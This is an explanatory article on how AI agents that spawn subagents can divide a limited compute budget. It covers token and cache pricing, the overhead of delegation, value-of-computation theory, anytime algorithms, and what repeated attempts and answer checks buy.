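# How AI agents should budget limited compute across recursively spawned subtasks

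## What a compute budget covers when agents spawn agents

A compute budget is a limit on how much computation an AI agent may use on a task. Whoever runs the agent can set the limit in tokens, model calls, dollars or minutes. A single agent can keep to the limit mostly by counting what it uses. But many agents can now start other agents to do parts of their work, and those agents can start more. One budget then has to cover all of them, and every agent that hands out work has to decide how much of the budget to give each subtask.

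### Agents, subagents and the execution tree

Each of these agents runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and continues it. The model processes text in short chunks called tokens. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates in *Pricing* that a token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. Claude models since version 4.6 have windows of a million tokens, and OpenAI's model page for *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000.

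An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the task, reasons, and then either writes a final answer or calls a tool, such as a web search or a computer command. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, and the model reads and reasons again. Each pass through the loop is called a turn.

When an agent starts another agent to handle a subtask, the first is called the parent and the second is called the child, or subagent. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the parent writes a message describing the subtask, and the child normally starts from that message in a fresh context window. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the child has no access to the parent's conversation or to the files the parent has already read. When the child finishes, it returns a report, and the parent reads the report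 but not the material behind it.

Suppose a user asks whether congestion charges have reduced traffic in London, Stockholm and Singapore. The agent that receives the question is the root. It starts three children, one for each city. The London child finds a good official report after two searches and returns a paragraph. The Stockholm child takes longer but does all the work itself. The Singapore child learns that the city sold paper permits from 1975 and replaced them with electronic tolls in 1998. The evidence on permits is in different places from the evidence on tolls, so the child starts two children of its own, waits for both, merges their findings and returns one report to the root. The root reads the three city reports and combines them into an answer, a step called synthesis.

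Six agents took part in that run. The execution tree is a diagram with a line from each parent to each of its children. Its depth is two because there are two levels of delegation below the root. An agent's fan-out is the number of children it started, which is three for the root and two for the Singapore agent. The four agents that delegated nothing are the leaves.

Real agent trees can be far larger. By default, Claude Code lets subagents nest three layers deep and run twenty at a time, with no limit on the total number a session can start. *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that in Anthropic's testing, the company's most capable public model could coordinate hundreds of subagents and sometimes more than a thousand.

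### What a budget can count

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | All text the model reads, on every turn | How much the model writes |
| Output tokens | All text the model writes, including its reasoning | How much the model reads |
| Model calls | Turns, summed over all agents | How long each turn is |
| Tool calls | Searches, page fetches, commands | How much text comes back |
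| Dollars | Tokens and tool fees at the provider's prices | How long the user waits |
| Elapsed time | The wait from question to answer | How many agents work at once |

These units don't convert into one another at a fixed rate. The number of calls is probably the loosest measure of compute. Anthropic puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens, a large page of technical documentation at 25,000 and the PDF of a research paper at 125,000. Under a cap of ten fetches, an agent could therefore take in about 25,000 tokens from ordinary web pages or 1.25 million from research papers, which is more than a million-token context window holds.

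Tokens are a better measure, though they aren't uniform either. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. Such gaps are partly physical. Wu and Deng (2026) point out in *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* that a model has to produce output tokens one after another, while input tokens mainly take up context and memory. They add that some reasoning tokens may be hidden from the customer. Prices also vary by model. The small Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens on prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, an eightieth of the Fable price, so a token budget only loosely limits spending if child agents may choose their own models. Token counts for the same text can vary by model too. Anthropic warns that the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) it introduced with Claude Opus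 4.7 may produce up to 35% more tokens.

A dollar budget covers most of this, including charges that aren't based on tokens, such as Anthropic's fees of $10 per thousand web searches and $0.08 per hour for running an agent session on its servers. It doesn't measure how long the run takes. If three child agents each need ten minutes and 100,000 tokens, running them in parallel instead of one after another cuts the wait from half an hour to ten minutes, but the run still uses 300,000 tokens.

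### Why reading dominates the cost

A language model retains nothing between requests. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that the software resends the full context on every turn: the instructions, every earlier message, every tool result, and anything new. A web page that an agent opens on its second turn is still in the model's input on the twentieth.

The total grows quickly. If each turn adds *a* tokens to the context, the model reads *a* tokens on the first turn, 2*a* on the second and so on, and over *n* turns it reads

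*a* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

An agent that rereads its full context every turn and adds 2,000 new tokens each time processes 420,000 tokens over 20 turns. Only 40,000 of those are new, and the other 380,000 are earlier text reread. Doubling the number of turns to 40 would raise the total to 1.64 million tokens, nearly four times as many.

At Fable 5.2's ordinary input price, 420,000 tokens cost $3.36. If the model wrote 500 of the 2,000 tokens added each turn, its output would total 10,000 tokens and cost $0.40. Reading would then cost more than eight times as much as writing, even though each output token costs five times as much as an input token.

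Prompt caching greatly reduces the compute needed to reread the same text. Before a model can reply, it has to process the whole prompt into an internal working state. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, calls this step prefill and identifies it as the compute-heavy part of handling input. With caching, the provider stores that state and loads it when the next request begins with exactly the same text. If a timestamp near the top changes with every request, the provider can't reuse the stored state for anything after it. By default, a stored entry expires after five minutes without use.

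On Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens to write text into the five-minute cache and $0.20 per million to read it back, a fortieth of the ordinary input price. In the 20-turn example, the agent writes 40,000 tokens into the cache for $0.40 and reads 380,000 back for a little under $0.08. Caching cuts the input cost from $3.36 to about $0.48, so the $0.40 of output is now nearly half the bill.

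Caching doesn't change the number of tokens the model reads, so a budget counted in raw tokens runs out just as fast with a cache as without one. The cost still grows with the square of the number of turns, but from a much lower base. On Fable 5.2, an agent that adds equal amounts each turn runs for about 100 turns before it spends more on re-reading cached tokens than on writing them to the cache. On Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, where a cached token costs a tenth of an ordinary one, this happens at turn 26.

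Ward (2026), in *Your prompt is 3% of the tokens*, measured similar proportions in the token use of one coding agent as it planned a piece of work in July 2026. The agent read 8.7 million tokens from the cache and wrote 1.17 million into it, while ordinary input came to 39,003 tokens and output to 29,957. Weighted by price, cache traffic made up about 92% of the cost. Without a cache, the run would have used roughly four times as many billable tokens. This was a single run on one team's setup, so the exact shares won't carry over to other agents. Cache writes were the largest cost, which suggests that the amount of new text an agent adds to its context affects the cost more than how often it rereads that text.

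### What one delegation adds to the bill

A subagent uses tokens before it starts its task. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes an illustrative session in which an agent asks a subagent to research how some software handles session timeouts. Before the subagent opens a file, its context holds 3,790 tokens: a 900-token system prompt, 1,800 tokens of project instructions, 970 tokens describing tools and skills, and a 120-token task message from the parent agent. The subagent then reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token report.

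The child reads the orientation on every turn, so although the orientation is shorter than the files, it can easily account for most of the tokens a short subtask reads. If the child opens the three sets of files one after another and then writes its report, it takes four turns and reads 26,460 tokens, of which 15,160, or 57%, are the orientation.

A fresh child usually can't use the parent's cache because its context opens with different text, so Anthropic has it build its own. A fork, a child that inherits the parent's entire conversation, can read the parent's cache, but it also carries all of that conversation. At Fable 5.2's cache-write price, a thousand children with 3,790 tokens of orientation each would cost about $38 before any of them did any work. If they all opened with identical text, differed only in the task message, and could read the shared text from one cache, the cost would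 fall to about $2. Starting them all at once would lose the saving, because a cache entry becomes available only after the first response begins. For this reason, Claude Code holds back all but the first agent in some batches for up to five seconds.

Orientation also includes material that the parent has already processed. Ward's planning agent fetched a ticket from an issue tracker, then started reviewers up to six times over three rounds. Each reviewer received the same ticket text and wrote it to its own cache. The figures above cover only the planning agent, so they exclude these cache writes.

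The budget also covers the child's report. Its tokens are billed at the output price when the child writes it, then as input when the parent first reads it and on every later turn the parent takes. A 420-token report adds little, but ten children that each return 5,000 tokens add 50,000 tokens to the parent's input on each of those turns.

A slow child can add a less obvious cost. If the parent's cache expires while it waits for the child, Martin notes, the parent has to write its whole context to the cache again. For a parent with 100,000 tokens of context on Fable 5.2, that write costs $1.00, whereas a cache read would have cost $0.02. The dollar is counted in the parent's spending, even though the child caused the delay. A one-hour cache avoids the problem but costs $16 per million tokens written.

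However, delegation does bring one real saving, because several short contexts involve less re-reading than one long context. Suppose the 20 turns from before are split evenly among four children, with 3,790 tokens of orientation for every agent in both arrangements. Leaving out the parent's own turns, the children's reading costs $1.57 without caching, compared with $3.97 for the single agent. With caching, it costs $0.58, compared with $0.53. At current prices, delegation of this size with caching therefore saves many tokens but no money, so it looks thrifty only if the budget is counted in tokens.

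### Committing the budget before the facts are in

The root has to set its children's budgets when it knows least about their subtasks. When it splits the congestion-charge question into three cities, it doesn't yet know that one official report will settle London or that Singapore has two schemes to cover. Researching each city first would also use budget, and what it reads would stay in its context. A child that delegates has the same problem, with a smaller budget and less compute to correct a mistake.

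Say the root has 600,000 tokens. It keeps 150,000 in reserve for synthesis and surprises and gives each city 150,000. The London child finishes after using 20,000. The Singapore child finds its two schemes, keeps 30,000 tokens for merging the results and gives each of its own children 60,000. If the best evidence on the 1975 permits turns out to be a research paper of 125,000 tokens, the agent assigned to it can't read the whole paper, while the London child has 130,000 unused tokens, which would be enough. Budget is stranded when it is assigned to a subtask that doesn't need it while another runs short. No agent made an obvious error, since an equal split was reasonable given what the root knew at the time.

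## How to decide whether a computation is worth its cost

If the root splits its budget equally, it treats a token used on London as worth the same as one used on Singapore. To do better, it needs a measure of what a computation is worth before running it. AI researchers worked out such a measure in the late 1980s, mostly for programs that played board games or advised doctors under time pressure, and called the approach rational metareasoning. Metareasoning is reasoning about how to reason, and in the rational kind a program chooses its computations as it would any other action, by weighing the expected benefit against the cost. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when James Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good proposed it independently.

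### The value of a computation

The standard definition comes from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the final decision from doing it, minus what it costs. If the agent will decide as soon as it has the result, that is

VOC(*c*) = E[ max over *a* of *U*(*a* | *b*′) ] − max over *a* of *U*(*a* | *b*) − cost(*c*)

Here *b* stands for the agent's current beliefs and *b*′ for its beliefs after seeing the result of computation *c*. *U*(*a* | *b*) is the expected worth of option *a* given beliefs *b*. The E in the first term averages over the results *c* might produce, because the agent doesn't know the result in advance.

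Suppose a coding agent can fix a bug in two ways. A quick patch is certain to be worth $6 to the user. A rewrite is worth $10 if a software library supports a particular feature and nothing if it doesn't, and the agent thinks the two cases equally likely. The rewrite's expected value is $5, so an agent that decides now will choose the patch. For $0.50, it can first send a subagent to read the library's documentation, which will show whether the feature exists. Half the time it will exist, and the agent will do the rewrite, worth $10. Otherwise the agent will use the patch, worth $6. The average is $8, which is $2 better than deciding now, so the check is worth $1.50 after its cost.

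If the patch were worth $9.50, the same check would raise the average only to $9.75, which is a net loss of 25 cents after subtracting the cost of the check. The agent would be just as unsure about the library, but its uncertainty would matter less. If a check can't change the decision, the agent loses the full cost of the check, however much it learns.

In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), a paper that dates from 1990, the program keeps doing the computation with the highest expected net value until none has a positive value, then makes the move that looks best. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) had already reported good results from a version of this rule at the board game Othello. That program soundly beat a standard search program that scored positions in the same way, and it examined significantly fewer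 of them. The refined version in Russell (2013) won six of eight games against an opponent searching six moves deep, examining 76,371 positions to the opponent's 4.64 million. Eight games is a small sample, but the sixtyfold difference in positions examined is unlikely to be due to luck.

### Two checks that pay only together

Suppose the rewrite needs two features, each with an independent 50% chance of existing, and checking for either one costs $0.50. The rewrite's expected worth falls to $2.50. If the first check succeeds, the expected worth rises to $5, which is still less than the patch's $6. Neither check can change the decision by itself, so by the formula above each is worth −$0.50, and the agent patches the bug immediately.

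That is a mistake. An agent whose first check succeeds is in the same position as in the earlier example, where one more check was worth $1.50. The first check has an even chance of succeeding, so it brings a benefit of $0.75 for its $0.50. The best plan is to check one feature, stop if it's missing, and otherwise check the other. This leaves the agent with $6.25 on average, compared with $6 for patching at once. If the agent started both subagents together to save time, it would pay $1.00 for a benefit of $1.00 and gain nothing.

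The formula goes wrong because it values each check as if the agent had to decide immediately afterwards. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes this one-step value from the full value of computation, which assumes that the agent continues optimally after the computation and subtracts the cost of everything it does next. To calculate the full value of the first check, the agent has to know the value of the second after each possible result of the first, and so on through all the checks it might make.

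Hay and colleagues state the full problem as a metalevel Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a standard model of making choices in sequence when their results are uncertain. In the metalevel version, the actions are computations rather than actions in the world.

| Part | Definition | In the bug example |
|---|---|---|
| State | The results of all computations so far | The first feature exists |
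| Action | One more computation, or stopping | Check the second feature, or choose a fix |
| Transition | The chance of each result, given the results so far | 50% present, 50% missing |
| Reward | Minus the cost of each computation, then the expected worth of the best option on stopping | −$0.50 per check, then $6 or $10 |

A fixed budget fits into this model if the state also records how much compute the agent has used. In principle, the agent can then solve the problem by working backwards from the last possible computation, as in the example.

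In practice the number of states grows too fast. Ten possible checks, each either not yet done or finished with one of three results, give about a million states, and twenty give about a trillion. A subagent's report is free text, so it has far more than three possible results.

### Approximations to the full value

The simplest option is to use the one-step value anyway, which researchers call the myopic or meta-greedy policy. Russell and Wefald called the assumption behind it "untenable in general", even though their Othello program did well with it. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic policy would do another computation, the optimal policy would too, so a myopic agent may stop too early but never too late. Callaway and colleagues add that the myopic policy is optimal when each further computation improves the decision by less than the one before.

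Subagents violate that condition at the start of every run, because a child begins by orienting itself, which does not improve any answer. A parent that valued delegation one turn at a time would therefore never start a child. The natural remedy is to value a larger unit of computation, such as a whole subtask, in one step.

Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy that looks further ahead by considering any number of computations, provided that they all concern the same option. It would find the two-check plan, since both checks concern the rewrite. In simulations with 25 options of unknown quality, it clearly did better than the myopic policy, which soon got stuck because no single computation could change its choice. However, the blinkered policy requires that computations about one option give no information about the others.

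Callaway and colleagues had a program learn to approximate the full benefit of a computation, which lies between the one-step benefit and the benefit of learning everything. Both are easier to calculate than the full benefit. Their method takes a weighted mix of the two, subtracts a penalty for cost, and tunes the weights by trial. On a task in which the program had to decide when to stop gathering evidence, the learned policy came within 5.2% of the best possible score at every cost level and beat the myopic policy by 20% on average. When they fitted weights to the exact values, the fit relied heavily on the benefit of learning everything when the cost of computation was low. At a hundred times that cost, it reduced to the one-step formula. The myopic rule is therefore least harmful when the cost of each computation is high relative to the stakes of the decision.

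A parent agent can't use any of these methods to rank subtasks by scoring each one separately. Hay and colleagues give an example with two uncertain options and a fallback whose value is known, where checking either option reduces the payoff by 0.2. The first option is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, and the second either 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability. The agent should check the first option if the fallback is worth 0, but the second if the fallback is worth 1. The uncertain options are the same in both cases, so no score calculated from each option alone could give the right order in both. Likewise, the value of researching a subtask depends on how good the parent's answer already is without it.

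### What a token costs inside a fixed budget

In the bug example, each check had a price in dollars. An agent with a fixed token budget often has no such price, because the user gains nothing from leftover tokens. Spending a token on one subtask instead means giving up the improvement it would have made elsewhere in the run, which economists call the token's shadow price.

Hay and colleagues faced the same problem in the board game Go. Their program had a set number of simulated games for each move and could carry unused ones over, so using a simulation now meant giving up its value on a later move. They doubted that anyone could estimate that value accurately, so they tried different fixed values and kept the one that won the most games. At 10,000 simulations per move, the program won 64% of its games against the same Go engine with its ordinary search. The advantage was largest at medium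 budgets, because stopping early led to bad moves when simulations were scarce, and a few extra simulations on a later move added little when they were plentiful.

The theory also gives a ceiling on average spending, which a parent can estimate before it delegates a subtask. The best policy never spends more on computation, on average, than the value of perfect information, which is what the agent would gain by learning every answer for free. For a subtask, that value is how much knowing everything about it would improve the final answer. In the two-check example, perfect information is worth $1.00, and the best plan spends $0.75 on average.

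The ceiling applies to the average, so a single run may rightly exceed it. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time. Each simulation of the second option gives one success or one failure, and only the difference between the two counts matters. After one success and one failure, the agent has used compute but is as uncertain as when it began, so if simulating was worthwhile then, it still is. This can repeat any number of times, though long runs are unlikely. A hard cap on a child agent will therefore sometimes stop one that was right to continue.

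### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

So far each computation has been a separate step, but many programs improve an answer gradually, and the decision is how long to let them run. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy called these anytime algorithms in 1988, and Eric Horvitz had described much the same idea a year earlier as flexible computation. An anytime algorithm has an answer ready whenever someone stops it. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, also ask that a small cut in running time cause only a small loss of quality, and that the answer approach the ideal one if the program runs long enough.

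A performance profile is a curve that gives the expected quality of the answer for each amount of time. With the curve and the cost of waiting, finding the stopping point is simple calculus. The program should stop when the curve's slope has fallen to the cost of another second. Horvitz and Breese work through a case in which quality after *t* seconds is 1 − *e*^(−*kt*) and each second costs *c*. The best stopping time is

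*t** = ln(*k*/*c*) / *k*

With *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.04, the program should run for 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. Doubling *c*, the penalty for delay, to 0.08 cuts the best running time to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02. If *c* is larger than *k*, the program shouldn't start, because even in the first moment the delay would take away more value than the computation adds.

A language-model agent isn't automatically interruptible. If it plans to read for 50,000 tokens before writing its report, stopping it at 49,000 may leave nothing. Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein called programs like this contract algorithms, to distinguish them from interruptible ones. A contract algorithm gives a good result for a budget it knows in advance, but may give none if it stops sooner. A child agent with a stated token limit is closer to a contract algorithm.

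Russell and Zilberstein also showed how to make a contract algorithm interruptible. The agent runs it with a budget of 1 unit, then 2, then 4, doubling each time and keeping the latest finished answer. If the interruption comes after the first run, the last finished run will have used more than a quarter of the total time spent. An agent that may lose its budget without warning can use this method to keep an answer available, but it may need up to four times as much compute to get an answer of the same quality.

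### Dividing time among modules

When several anytime programs feed into one another, each has its own performance profile, but they share one total amount of time. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the resulting control problems. One is how to divide a fixed amount of time among the modules so that the final output is as good as possible. Zilberstein and Russell's work on this problem is the direct precursor to splitting a token budget over subtasks.

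A module that combines the work of others can't have a single curve, because the quality of its output depends on its running time and the quality of its inputs. Zilberstein and Russell gave each module a conditional performance profile, which predicts output quality from both. Searching every possible division of time is impractical even for small systems, since there are more than four trillion ways to divide 100 units among ten modules.

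For a tree there is a much shorter route. Start at the leaves and work towards the root. At each module *v* with children 1 to *k*, calculate the best quality *Q* that the whole branch can reach with *t* units:

*Q*ᵥ(*t*) = max of *q*ᵥ(*t*₀; *Q*₁(*t*₁), …, *Q*ₖ(*t*ₖ)), over all splits with *t*₀ + *t*₁ + … + *t*ₖ = *t*

Here *q*ᵥ is the module's own conditional profile and *t*₀ is the time it keeps for itself. The parent module then treats the entire branch as one program with the curve *Q*ᵥ.

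Suppose the Singapore agent's two children produce a permit report and a toll report. With one, two or three units of budget, the permit report reaches a quality of 0.30, 0.70 or 0.80, and the toll report 0.60, 0.70 or 0.75. Singapore's quality is the average of the two, and merging them uses no budget. The best splits give Singapore 0.30 with one unit, 0.45 with two, 0.65 with three and 0.70 with four. The root needs only those four numbers from Singapore to divide its budget among the cities, and it needs no information about the grandchildren. But the third unit adds more quality than the second, so a root that hands out one unit at a time to the city with the highest marginal return could stop funding Singapore too soon.

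Zilberstein and Russell proved that these local choices produce the best overall division of the budget if two conditions hold. First, better inputs must never make a module's output worse, so that improving a child's output within its share of the budget never hurts its parent's. Second, each module must pass its output to only one parent, so that a choice in one branch affects the others only through the budget it uses. The method stays fast as long as no module has many children, because the number of splits to compare at each step grows quickly with the number of children.

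The second condition fails when branches can share a result. Suppose the London and Stockholm agents both need an account of how traffic would have changed without a charge. Producing it takes 40,000 tokens, and it would improve each city's report as much as 30,000 tokens used elsewhere. If each agent considers only its own report, neither will produce the account, even though one shared copy would be worth 60,000 tokens across the two reports.

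The exact fix is to try every possible allocation to the shared module, optimise the rest as a tree each time, and keep the best result. With three shared modules and 100 possible allocations for each, this takes a million rounds of optimisation. Zilberstein and Russell showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves all large cases quickly.

Agents in an execution tree often need overlapping information, even though every child reports to one parent, so the tree isn't the easy case it appears to be. The six reviewers in Ward's coding run, who all received the same ticket, are a mild example. The first condition can also fail, because a more thorough child may write a longer report, which uses more of the parent's budget each time the parent reads it. Above all, Zilberstein and Russell assumed that someone had measured the profiles beforehand, but a parent that has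 just invented a subtask has no profile for it and has to guess.

### Teaching a language model to weigh its reasoning

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, carried the value of computation over to language models. They treated a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, as a sequence of computations, and defined the chain's reward as

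reward = log *p*(correct answer | question and chain) − log *p*(correct answer | question) − γ × number of tokens in the chain

The first two terms measure how much the chain raises the probability that the model gives the correct answer. The last term is the cost, with γ set to 0.1. For each question, the model wrote four chains. The researchers kept those that scored above the question's average, trained the model on them, and repeated the process five times. The training questions covered school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

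On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the average chain fell to 146 tokens, with 63.5% accuracy. The same model averaged 254 tokens and 56.4% accuracy when it learned from worked examples in the prompt, and 215 tokens and 61.9% accuracy after STaR, an earlier training method that rewards only correct answers. A 3-billion-parameter model used 35% fewer tokens than with worked examples and 23% fewer than with STaR, and was again slightly more accurate than with STaR. The trained models also learned to adjust length to the question, writing chains up to 50% shorter when they could have answered without reasoning.

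The method follows the theory less closely than its reward suggests. The second term of the reward is the same for all four chains on a question, so it cancels out when the researchers compare each chain with the average. Training therefore favours the most efficient of the chains the model wrote, without testing whether any of them was worth writing. Computing the reward also requires the correct answer, which an agent doesn't have when it is deciding whether to start a subtask. The experiments used small models from 2024 that reasoned for a few hundred tokens, without tools or subagents.

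Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe this work as evidence that cost-benefit principles can operate in modern language models, though they say it improves reasoning the models can already do and adds no separate step for monitoring that reasoning. They propose such a step, in which the model estimates a task's difficulty and selects a strategy before it writes anything. They cite other researchers' findings in support: models that start on a poor line of reasoning seldom recover and lose about 20% in accuracy. If so, a little computation at the start can help far more than the same amount used for checking later. Oh and Gobet base their design on theories from psychology and report no experiments, so it remains open whether the extra step would improve results enough to justify the computation it uses.

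### The cost of deciding

Working out what a computation is worth is itself a computation. An agent deliberating over whether to start a subagent could first deliberate over whether that deliberation is worthwhile, and so on without end, using compute at every level. Russell and Subramanian concede in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that choosing computations is often harder than solving the original problem. Russell's Othello results understate the computation used, because they count the positions the program examined but not the work of deciding which to examine. Russell admits that the formula for deciding this was awkward to evaluate during play, and the program relied on approximations and tables calculated in advance.

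Horvitz and Breese stop the regress by making the top-level decision quick. They divide the total time into time for executing a solution, time for planning it, and a small constant for deciding how to divide the other two. The constant is small because that decision only requires putting a few numbers into a formula like the one for *t** above. Planning may deserve a large share of the time. In one simple version of their model, execution speed is *k*₀ without planning, and each second of planning adds *l*. If quality is 1 − 1/(speed × execution time), the best execution time equals the planning time plus *k*₀/*l*, so planning can take up nearly half of the total time but never more.

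Russell and Subramanian have the designer settle how the agent should deliberate before it runs. Their standard, bounded optimality, applies to the agent's program. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine could run would do better across the situations the agent will face. The designer looks for that program once, and the agent then follows it without having to justify each step of its thinking. De Sabbata and colleagues similarly train a model beforehand to recognize when to reason at length, so it uses no computation on that decision later. Callaway and colleagues also learn their policy in advance, and in a simulated tornado emergency its benefits outweighed the computation it used.

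An agent that starts subagents can mostly avoid an endless regress of deciding whether to deliberate by keeping the cost of each decision in proportion to what it could save. At Claude Fable 5.2's output price, 500 tokens of thought about whether to delegate cost 2 cents. If the subagent would cost 50 cents, the thought pays for itself when it prevents a wasted delegation more than once in 25 times. Thinking first about whether to have that thought could save at most 2 cents, so it's rarely worthwhile. Learning a delegation rule in advance is cheaper still, but the rule's reliability then depends on the choice of training tasks. A rule tuned on short coding jobs may be badly wrong for a week of archival research, and an agent that only follows the rule can't detect the error.

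## What extra compute buys on a single subtask

A parent without a measured performance profile for a subtask can still expect some curve shapes more than others. Researchers have measured many such curves by giving language models different compute budgets on the same maths, science and programming questions. They call this test-time compute because it is used to run a trained model rather than to train one. Most of the questions need no tools, so the results are only a rough guide to a subtask that does, such as the Singapore permits.

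### Trying again

The simplest way to spend more is to try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened on the others. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

*P*(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The next attempt matters only if the first *k* have all failed and it succeeds, so it adds *p*(1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Attempts so far | Success so far, *p* = 0.5 | Next attempt adds | Success so far, *p* = 0.05 | Next attempt adds |
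|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 points | 0% | 5 points |
| 1 | 50% | 25 | 5% | 4.8 |
| 2 | 75% | 12.5 | 9.8% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 3.1 | 18.5% | 4.1 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.05 | 40.1% | 3.0 |

Four attempts are almost certain to solve the easier subtask, while the harder one needs 45 attempts to reach a 90% chance of success. Returns diminish on both, but more slowly on the harder one. A first attempt at the harder subtask adds more to its chance of success than a fifth attempt adds to the easier one's.

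A parent rarely knows *p*, and using an average in the formula overestimates the chance of success. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, has an average success rate of 27% across 128 competition maths problems. If every problem had *p* = 0.27, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Using the measured success rates instead gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

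Each failure is therefore evidence that the model can't do the subtask. Suppose the model has a *p* = 0.5 chance of success per attempt on half of a parent's subtasks and can't do the other half at all. A first attempt succeeds 25% of the time. After three failures, the chance that the subtask is feasible is one in nine, and a fourth attempt succeeds less than 6% of the time.

The same mixture explains why benchmark scores climb slowly. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over a whole benchmark, it often shrinks only as a power of that number. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traces this slower decline to a small share of problems with tiny success rates. Once the easy problems are solved, each additional one often takes exponentially more compute,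 according to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026).

### A success has to be recognised

If twenty subagents look for the number of permits sold in 1975 and one finds the right figure, the parent gains little unless it can tell which figure is right. Coverage is the chance that at least one attempt is right, and it can be far higher than the accuracy of the final answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct up to 10,000 attempts at each maths problem. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000, but the best accuracy from choosing an answer by majority vote or with a trained scoring model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

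Extra attempts solved more problems when software could check the answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports with tests for each fix, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. With five attempts it solved 29.6%, while a single attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% and cost about five times as much.

Most checks are less reliable than that, and Iyengar derives what they do to the curve. Let a check accept a right answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability *f*. Each attempt then has a chance *a* = τ*p* of being right and passing, and a chance *s* = τ*p* + *f*(1 − *p*) of passing at all. If the agent submits one of the accepted answers at random, its chance of submitting a right one after *N* attempts is

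*S*(*N*) = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

The chance that the agent submits a right answer never exceeds *a*/*s*, the share of accepted answers that are right, however large *N* becomes. With τ = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, this limit is 90% for *p* = 0.5 but only 32% for *p* = 0.05. Ten attempts at the harder subtask include a right answer 40% of the time, and the agent submits one 25% of the time.

An answer that passes only after many failures deserves suspicion, because the failures suggest a low *p*. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that the share of false positives among accepted maths answers rises with the number of attempts needed to get one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports that extra attempts soon lowered the expected payoff when each wrong answer that got through, such as code with a subtle bug, carried a penalty.

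Adding judges helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems were marked correct by at least six of eight language-model judges. Checking an answer by running it is usually better. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, had each of five low-cost models write three programs for each of 100 tasks. When each model read its three programs and picked one, 376 of the 500 submissions were correct. Picking the program that passed the most public examples for the task gave 453 correct submissions and cost 12 to 49% less. Much of the gap arose because the judging step sometimes returned nothing usable. Keeping the first available program in those cases would have recovered 61 submissions.

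### Longer reasoning or more attempts

Extra compute can be used in parallel, for independent attempts, or sequentially, with the model reasoning for longer or revising an earlier answer. *s1* (2025) extended its model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop, which raised the model's score on AIME, a hard American school maths competition, from 50% to 57%.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared revising an answer with making fresh attempts on competition maths, using a model they had trained to revise. Easy questions did best when the whole budget went to revisions, while harder ones did best when part of it went to fresh attempts. They explain that revising repairs an answer already on the right track, while starting again can find a different approach. When revising, the model also turned about 38% of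 its correct answers into wrong ones, so they chose among all the versions instead of taking the last.

Yang and colleagues put this trade-off into a formula. If the first answer is right with probability *p*, and revision fixes a fraction *r* of wrong answers and spoils a fraction *d* of right ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − *p*)*r* − *pd*

Revision helps only when *p* < *r*/(*r* + *d*), where *p* is the chance that the child's first answer is right, *r* is the chance that revision fixes a wrong answer, and *d* is the chance that it spoils a right one. With *r* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.05, revision helps a child that is right less than 80% of the time. With *d* = 0.38, the limit drops to about 34%. In one test, a round of critique and revision took DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 46 to 48 correct answers on 60 maths problems, at nearly twice the cost. On 160 tasks that involved operating apps, the same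 model's score fell from 48.7% to 34.4% when it stopped to review its work every two steps. The formula for repeated attempts doesn't apply to subtasks where the agent has already sent a message or deleted a file, because it can't discard the attempt and start again.

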